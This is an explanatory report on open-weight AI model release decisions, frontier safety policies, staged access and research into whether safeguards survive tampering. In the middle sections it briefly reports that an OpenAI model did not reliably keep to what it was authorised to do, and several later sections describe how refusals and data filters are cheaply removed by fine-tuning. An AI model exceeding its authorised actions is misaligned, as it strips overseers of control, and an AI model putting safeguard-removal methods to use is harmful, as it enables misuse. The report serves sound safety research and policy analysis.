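The trial found some signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they tended to succeed sooner. They also generally got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the AI models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

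This result does not prove that models don't help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested beginners working alone on separate tasks with the equipment provided. It does not show what a trained biologist could do with a model, or what a beginner could do with the more capable models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. AISI's internal studies, in which novices did succeed, are more worrying.

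The trial does not compare open models with closed ones either, since all the models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. However, the researchers used versions without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the AI group roughly stands in for people using an equally capable open model with its safeguards removed. On that reading, open models at the mid-2025 level gave novices a modest advantage at most. Open models are now well past that level, and nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

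### How small risks add up

One objection to judging releases by their marginal risk applies even when the evidence is good. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose an open model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than it was before. Its developer can accurately report a small marginal risk. A competitor then publishes a better model, compares it with the one already available, and also finds an increase of 10%. After ten such releases, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start, although each developer reported an increase of only 10%.

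A developer could reply that this comparison is the right one for its own decision, because nobody can recall the earlier models and withholding the new one would prevent only the harm it adds. That is correct, but someone also needs to track the total harm by comparing each new model with the situation at a fixed date, such as before any open model could carry out an intrusion. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for such baselines. Tracking the total is difficult in practice because no single developer is responsible for it, and each has a commercial reason to prefer a comparison with the models already available.

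Better defences can also bring the total back down, in which case the ten increases do not simply multiply. Whether this happens depends on how quickly defenders act between releases.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release may be likely even if every developer tries hard to judge the risk correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, the party with the highest opinion of the action decides for all of them, and that party is also the most likely to have overestimated the action's value.

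Suppose that ten developers each have a similar model, and that publishing its weights would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a release is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them publishes. With twenty developers, that chance rises to about 64%. If commercial pressure raises each developer's chance of error from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of ten publishes is about 65%.

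These figures hold only if the developers make their mistakes independently, which is unrealistic because they read the same research, hire from the same universities and often run the same tests. If they all relied entirely on one test, they would all make the same mistakes, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 5% however many developers there were. A mixture of shared and separate errors gives a result in between. Suppose a flawed test gives every developer the wrong answer 2.5% of the time, and each developer also has a 2.6% chance of making its own error. Each one is still wrong about 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten publishes by mistake is about 25%.

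Correlated judgements are therefore less dangerous than independent ones by this measure. But if the shared test is wrong, no developer disagrees, so nobody is warned of the error.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that developers in this position defer to the group to some extent. A developer who knows that nine others have looked at similar evidence and held back should take this as a reason to doubt its own conclusion. A majority vote would be far safer than leaving the choice to each developer. If ten developers judge independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous model safe, the chance that six or more vote to release it is about three in a million. But if every developer had a veto, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, the group would block a beneficial release 40% of the time. The established companies would also be tempted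 to vote against a cheaper competitor.

Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that China's Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Both steps make it harder for attackers to get the newest tools, but they would lose much of their effect if any other developer published a similarly capable model without such precautions.

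### Using the delay to prepare

Open models have usually matched the abilities of closed ones after a delay, and the length of that delay matters to both sides of the debate over publishing them. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated the delay at about four months. AISI estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. That evaluation came long before Kimi K3. When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on its general index, about three points below the strongest closed model.

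These measurements are not interchangeable, because a gap of three points cannot be converted into months. A model that is four months behind on average may also match the best models, or trail them by a year, on the skill a particular attack requires. The delay may also depend partly on how well closed developers protect their models. The White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot had denied doing. If the accusation is true, tighter protection would lengthen the delay.

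Some people think powerful models will spread whatever governments do, so defenders should use the months between the first closed model with a dangerous skill and the first open one, which they see as the best chance to protect the public. Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that restrictions won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers and may favour large AI companies, so institutions must become resilient enough to cope with widely available AI.

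Some AI companies already help organisations strengthen their cybersecurity before a powerful model is widely available. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Z.AI told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. If an organisation repairs a flaw before attackers have the tool to find it, the later release does it very little harm. For biology, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier to an attack and that stronger measures may be available at later stages. For instance, a company that sells genetic material can check its customers and their orders, whichever model they have used.

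The main criticism is that some defences take much longer than others. A software company can sometimes write and release a fix within days, but a hospital with old servers may not install it for years. Amodei expects biology to be much worse. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take several years at best. If defences took three years and open models were seven months behind, the capability would be freely available to attackers for 29 months before the protection was ready. The biology trial gives some reason to doubt that models were this capable by mid-2025, but it does not show when they will be.

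Defenders also cannot count on the delay. It starts only when someone notices the new skill in a closed model, and it ends when the first developer publishes, who may be the most optimistic of ten or twenty. Preparing defences therefore cannot fully replace restricting models, because it works only if developers withhold the weights for long enough. For hacking tools, a few months of restricted access and rapid repairs may make a later release reasonable. For a model that could give real help with a pandemic virus, the delay would have to last years, and no developer can guarantee that by withholding only its own weights.

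## How do developers decide what to release, and to whom?

Many large developers have written rules for release decisions, usually called frontier safety policies. These rules are if-then commitments. If tests find that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must add specified protections before release or not release the model. Zhang counted twelve developers with such a policy in April 2026. Nearly all the policies cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and all began as voluntary promises. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which publish some of the most capable open-weight models, were not among the twelve.

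### Testing what a model can do

A developer can give a model questions and tasks that a computer marks automatically, pay experts to try to get dangerous help from it, or compare people who have the model with people who don't. Automatic tests are cheap and easy to repeat. One that Zhang describes has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. But someone who can get the right answer from a model may still be unable to use that answer. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models of about the same age did not clearly affect whether novices finished the core tasks. A developer that ran only one of these studies could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

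Tests are also much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public even though, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

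An open-weight model needs a harder test because the developer has to find out what people could do with it after removing its safeguards and training it further. OpenAI tried this in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. To imitate a highly skilled, well-funded hostile user, its researchers fine-tuned copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open and closed models.

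OpenAI published the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The altered model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level, but the gap was sometimes small. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b was 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not advance them substantially, and it released the model.

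This improved on testing only the version that refuses harmful requests. But the results are weak evidence about attackers in late 2026, who have better methods and can still download the same file.

### Deciding how much danger is too much

A danger threshold usually refers to the kind of person a model might help. Zhang compared the twelve policies and found that some describe this person in much more detail than others. Magic, a small American developer, worries about a malicious actor with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Google DeepMind mentions "low to medium resourced actors". Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI don't describe the attacker at all.

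The description affects the result of the test. A model that fails a hacking task in five attempts may succeed in a hundred, so testers have to decide how many attempts the attacker could afford. Zhang proposes that developers fill in a profile of the attacker before they start, using six attributes:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into an existing app | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
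| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Equipment | Whatever the public can get | Large, lasting facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

If two companies filled in the profile, outsiders could see whether their results differed because of the models or because the companies had assumed different attackers. For a hosted model, a developer might reasonably focus on the people it expects to let in, but open weights reach everyone in the table. Tse and colleagues add that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for people with no skill, so a developer cannot assume that unskilled attackers will have only the original version.

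Developers still have to decide how much risk from a given attacker to accept, which Zhang's proposal does not cover.

### Who decides, and who can check

A company's management normally makes the final decision on release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

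Outsiders have much less power. Zhang notes that California and the EU require developers to disclose how they manage risks, but that governments have mostly enforced transparency rather than prescribing particular protections. Outside testers such as AISI and METR can find problems a company has missed, but they depend on the access the company gives them. Özcan and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot verify whether a company has followed its own policy. They point out that Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

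In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. This could make the evidence behind a release much more trustworthy. But even an evaluator with full access cannot stop a release unless the company or a law grants that power.

Anyone can examine an open-weight model after its release, but finding a serious problem then is too late to prevent the release. Tse and colleagues therefore want auditors to have full access to the weights beforehand.

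### Choosing safeguards

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights cannot rely on filters or account monitoring, so it has to make the model itself less dangerous. In autumn 2026, two Chinese companies said they had done this by leaving hacking material out of the training data.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. No independent party has verified the figures.

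Even if they are accurate, the reduction is modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company can meet that aim by publishing models weaker than the best closed ones, and still give people who rely on downloaded models a better hacking tool than they had before.

Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November. It said it had limited the model's cyber training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and had excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, along with a report on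 its safety tests. Until that report came out, outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the results.

Removing skills from a model also hinders defenders, who often need to attack their own systems to find out whether they are safe. The founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that leaving out offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though "not perfect".

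### Choosing the users

Anthropic offers Claude Fable for general use and restricts Claude Mythos, which it first offered for defensive security work, to approved users. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may be true, though an outsider can't easily tell how close the model came to that threshold.

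The split gives defenders a strong tool without giving it to everyone, and Anthropic can add or remove users as it learns more, unless the state prevents it, as the US briefly did with its June 2026 order. The split also lets Anthropic decide who counts as a defender. A bank with a security department will probably find it easier to get approved than a small charity with the same flaw in its website.

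OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite giving it the highest cyber-risk rating in its framework, but the rating limited which functions most people could use. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model the company had classed as "Critical" for cyber risk. Two days later, OpenAI began giving it to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

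Other companies have restricted access by keeping the weights of their best models private. Meta was long the best-known American publisher of open weights. In April 2026, it released its first closed model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights or a technical paper, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. But Hindustan Times reported in August that Meta had also released an open model, Muse Glimmer.

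Alibaba did something similar on 16 November 2026 with Qwen4-Max, which customers can use only as a hosted model. It promised to publish smaller models from the same series. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model, claims it beats GPT-6.1-Sol* relays a report that Alibaba had also filtered offensive hacking skills from the training data. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba had not published a technical report or a model card, a document that usually describes a model's tests and limits.

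Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, as it had long done with its largest models. Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* reports that the first exception was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba published in August 2026. The return to closed weights came a month after China proposed export controls on leading models, and weeks after CrowdStrike reported attacks that used a DeepSeek model. It also keeps paying customers on Alibaba's own servers. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* gives no reason for the change, but safety, the coming export rules and money may all have played a part.

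### Widening, pausing and withdrawing

A staged release is useful only if the developer is willing to stop between stages. Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its training, tools or form of release changes. A model that was safe enough for fifty security companies may not be safe enough for the public, and a safe chatbot may become unsafe when it is turned into an agent.

OpenAI paused or delayed work on its models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents with its agents, it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that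 it had additional safeguards.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The description of the pauses, by contrast, comes from OpenAI itself.

The shelved release is the best recent evidence that a company will let a bad test result override its commercial plans. The pauses are weaker evidence that the written policies work, because they followed incidents that the policies had failed to prevent. OpenAI also decided for itself when to start each pause and what would be enough to end it.

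### Proposals for releasing weights

Hosted models allow this kind of correction. For open weights, two groups have proposed rules meant to get the decision right before release.

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Under their proposal, most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, under conditions like those of UK Biobank, which vets the scientists who use its medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world would then have no access to them. They want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting the thresholds, which would make it harder for a company to choose a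 threshold that its own model stays below.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | When a model belongs in it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protections from the developer and the hosting platforms | Releases in stages, vets users, or offers a hosted version first |
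| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in hacking or biology | Suspends the release and reassesses |

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would help them do. It then compares the danger with society's ability to withstand the harm. If that ability improves, a model that was too dangerous one year can be acceptable the next.

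Suppose a developer has trained a large model called Heron and wants to publish the weights. (The model and its scores are invented, and Tse and colleagues don't reduce the decision to a single score.) With its safeguards on, Heron completes 20% of a set of break-in exercises based on real flaws in common software. That might be acceptable for a hosted service with good monitoring. The developer's staff then imitate an attacker, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on hacking and connect it to tools. Its score rises to 55%. The best open model already available scores 45% after the same treatment.

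The developer has to use the 55% figure, because an attacker with the weights could do the same work. The marginal risk is smaller, at ten percentage points, but many hospitals have not fixed the flaws that Heron exploits. The developer puts Heron in the yellow zone, giving software makers and security companies early access and offering everyone else a hosted version with filters. Four months later, most of the flaws have been fixed and most hospitals have installed the updates. The altered Heron now completes only 25% of the exercises. The developer checks for new flaws, moves Heron to the green zone and publishes the weights.

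If the altered Heron could give a trained biologist serious help with a pandemic virus, it would be in the red zone and the release would stop. Four months of preparation would achieve very little, so the developer might have to train a new version without the dangerous material and test it from the beginning.

Suppose someone writes a better agent program a year after publication, and it raises Heron's score to 80%. The developer can reclassify Heron as red, warn defenders and ask hosting platforms to delete copies, but it cannot take the model back. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a larger margin of safety for open models than for hosted ones.

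The zones organise the decision sensibly but leave a lot to judgement. Tse and colleagues offer no formula for weighing the danger against society's defences, so two honest developers could put Heron in different zones. They also leave out the risk of losing control of an agent, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This seems too generous to open release, since no developer could lock away a published model as OpenAI did with its research model after the Hugging Face attack.

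### Profit, competition and licences

A company that applies any of these rules has a conflict of interest if it also profits from the release. Test results are often ambiguous, and a company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong reason to interpret them favourably. It can also revise the threshold, and both can happen without anyone being dishonest.

Competition can undermine a developer's precautions. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company flagged in 2025 as a potentially high risk for weapons of mass destruction, with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. By July 2025, the updated R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure danger, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally risky. But if it was, Anthropic's precautions did little to protect the public from that risk.

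A company with close competitors may decide that pausing alone is pointless. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, since a pause could hand the lead to a less careful company. But if every leading developer adopted the same rule, none of them would pause in a close race, when they would also have the least time for testing.

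Developers sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Moonshot accepted a lower score on its own test. But either company could reverse its decision, and no competitor had to make the same choice.

Some developers try to keep a little control over open weights through the licence, which can work for commercial terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 Thinking requires companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users to display the model's name prominently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. A company of that size has public products, lawyers and assets, so Moonshot has a reasonable chance of noticing a breach and acting on it.

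A ban on hacking or weapons work is much harder to enforce, because a criminal group that already breaks the law has little reason to respect a licence. Licence restrictions also don't reliably stay attached when people modify a model and upload it again, Tse and colleagues note, so someone who downloads the new version may never see them.

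## Can safeguards survive once the weights are downloaded?

Every copy of the weights includes the safeguards built into them, but often not the licence terms. Anyone who has a copy can still try to train the safeguards away, and no published method reliably prevents this. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked much better than most attempts to make a finished model safe. However, researchers in one 2026 study restored the missing ability with about $80 of computing. Nearly all the evidence comes from models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so it is a weak guide to the largest ones.

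### Why refusals are shallow

A model gets most of its knowledge and skills from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It learns which requests to refuse in a much shorter stage afterwards. This later training mostly changes when the model uses what it knows and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who call the change a "wrapper" around the model's abilities. A little more training can bring a hidden ability back.

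People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which could happen when a hospital adapts a model to its own records.

Monitoring runs on the provider's servers, so it doesn't come with downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter for requests and answers alongside the weights. Tse and colleagues think this is worthwhile because it prevents some accidents and deters unskilled users, but anyone can run the weights without the filter.

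Models without safeguards are easy to find, as the thousands on Hugging Face show. OpenAI's gpt-oss alone has led to hundreds of them, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

In the broadest comparison so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that left the model's general ability largely intact. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it, which shows that the models' refusals gave very little protection. The score measures how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, so it does not prove that these fairly small models knew anything dangerous.

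Developers seldom report hostile fine-tuning tests before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues could find published results for only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, there is no hidden knowledge to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They kept the usual training objective, which is to minimise

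L(θ) = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

Here θ stands for the weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. The error L falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. The researchers changed only the text.

The first filter flagged about 8% of the documents, those containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version of the method removed them all. A milder version used a small classifier to identify and restore harmless documents among those flagged in the final part of the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

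The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on one kind of biothreat test. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. They report that the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. That was more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

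In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of 10,000 training steps costs about $50. They treat that many steps as enough to undo the filter, while O'Brien and colleagues describe it as the amount the filter withstood. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who could run a few thousand more steps for little extra money.

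O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing power. The documents they used for the attack came from a research project that had cost over $200,000, including its tests, and dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Their argument is reasonable when few people have written the knowledge down, but it fails when the missing data are public.

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at AISI, trained models that predict protein sequences instead of words, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and left viral proteins out of the training data. As intended, the models got worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at others, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the protein families they had removed, which restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost the most for the largest model,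 between $47 and $79. Protein sequences are available from public databases, so an attacker would not need to pay experts to write them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, improved the filter by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. Models can learn a surprising amount from fragments: GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from a few phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of only about 30. Token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about the level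 of guessing, with a slight loss in biology and no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The 2026 results therefore confirm that filtering works and suggest that it works better in larger models, but they give much less reason to expect the effect to last.

Another approach is for the developer to train the dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the weights and remove that part before publication. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run could then produce a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have shown this approach only at small scale.

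### Knowledge, skills and looking things up

Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which do not depend on knowing any particular fact. Earlier attempts to prevent abusive text by filtering had mixed results and sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

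None of these studies tested programming, but filtering would probably work much less well there. A model needs the same understanding of code, networks and common mistakes to repair a system as to break into one. That understanding comes from the ordinary code that makes the model useful, so a filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably ruin its ability to program. Even medicine and biology are hard to separate, as the slight loss in biology shows. Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this pattern, since the model kept most of its hacking ability after the company removed cyber-related data.

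An agent can also look up what its model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models answered well. They resisted answering when the researchers added circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal signals for harmful text but not for harmless text. But no model resisted an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the passage.

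The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert given the passage, so the test shows that a filtered model can read, not that it can plan an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the passage could read it without the model. That point is less reassuring for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine them. Blocking the agent's searches would not solve the problem, because a person running downloaded weights can store the papers on the same machine.

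### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to anticipate the attacker. They train the model so that later attempts to teach it something dangerous make slow progress. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one version as a min-max problem, which in simplified form is

min over θ of [ max over δ of D(θ + δ) ]

D measures the model's dangerous ability, and δ is a small change that an attacker makes to the weights. The developer first works out the most damaging δ and then looks for weights that limit the damage. In practice, the developer also has to preserve the model's useful abilities. The defense may fail if a real attacker makes a larger change than the developer simulated.

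The best-known early method, TAR, published by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024, trains models against simulated fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it was delicate and needed a lot of computation. In earlier tests, it had struggled against real fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. A TAR model was also among the five defended models that failed in tests by Hossain and colleagues, who note that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in independent tests the best withstood only several hundred.

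A more promising result came in November 2026. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, start working against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Their models learn from filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps they take one step in the wrong direction on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. In simplified form, that step is

new θ = θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(θ)

The error in predicting medical text is ℓ, and ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error grows fastest. The normal step size is η, and c multiplies it, usually by five. Steps in that direction make the model worse at medicine while it learns everything else.

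In a model with 113 million weights, undoing this took three times as much medical text as undoing document filtering. In a model with about a billion weights, it took 20 times as much. The trend is encouraging, but the largest model still matched an unfiltered one after further training on only about 0.01% as much text as was used in its pretraining.

That seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood far more text, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi considered a defence undone once the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about biological threats. A model may learn a subject's vocabulary and style well before it can answer questions about it. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the suppressed model's performance on medical questions recovered more slowly than the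 filtered model's.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. This appeals to developers because they don't have to repeat the pretraining. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h(dangerous text) − r‖² + α · ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

The model's internal signals are h, and h₀ is their value before unlearning. The first term pushes the signals for dangerous text towards a random pattern, r. The second keeps the signals for harmless text as they were, and α sets the balance between the two.

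Unlearning often hides knowledge in a model without removing it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method.

Glarou and Jaggi compared four defences in models with about a billion weights. The last two columns show the change in error relative to a model trained on unfiltered text, so a positive number means worse performance.

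| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it (million tokens) | General text | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Adding RMU to the filter made the model only a little more resistant to tampering and hurt its performance in biology the most. Suppression was clearly the better addition here, although Glarou and Jaggi caution that they tested only medicine and did not try every kind of tampering.

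Researchers are still improving unlearning. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the failures to models learning to suppress knowledge instead of losing it, and reports better results from a method designed to prevent this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a more robust method but cautions against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. Independent testers have broken many earlier defences, so a developer would be unwise to rely on either result when deciding whether to publish a dangerous model.

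### Marks and signatures

Other techniques help identify a model. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights, and an investigator can sometimes work out which original model an altered version came from. This could help a hosting platform find renamed copies of a model it has agreed to remove. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat these techniques with some effort, but that the techniques make anonymous misuse harder. They don't help find a copy on a private machine that nobody else can inspect.

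A digital signature lets anyone who downloads a model check that the file came from the developer and that nobody has changed it. To create one, the developer computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. The check protects a hospital from installing a sabotaged copy, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using an altered model, because the weights run just as well when the check fails.

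A provider can also mark the text or images its hosted model produces, but someone running the weights on their own hardware can switch the marking off or remove it with further training.

Restraining someone who has downloaded the weights would require a lock on the file itself. Some researchers propose encrypting the weights so that they run only on chips with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. If it worked, whoever issued the keys could withhold them, and the model would no longer be open in the way its users value.

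## Can a government decide who uses a model that runs on its developer's servers?

A government can if it has power over the developer. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. The legal basis was doubtful, but that made little practical difference because Anthropic obeyed at once and the government lifted the restriction before any court is known to have ruled on it.

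### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Mythos, the restricted version, has fewer safeguards. The government had received a preview before the release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. That included a customer in Paris, a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago, and Anthropic's foreign staff. US citizens and permanent residents could have kept using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

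Asking each user for a passport would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests also come from agents and internal tools that other companies have connected to a model. If an American bank's software sends requests for staff in six countries, Anthropic may see only the bank's account, so the bank would have to check the passports.

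On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). It let "certain trusted partners" on an attached list use Mythos without a licence, as well as foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. The version with fewer safeguards was therefore available again first, to organisations the government had approved, while the public version remained unavailable.

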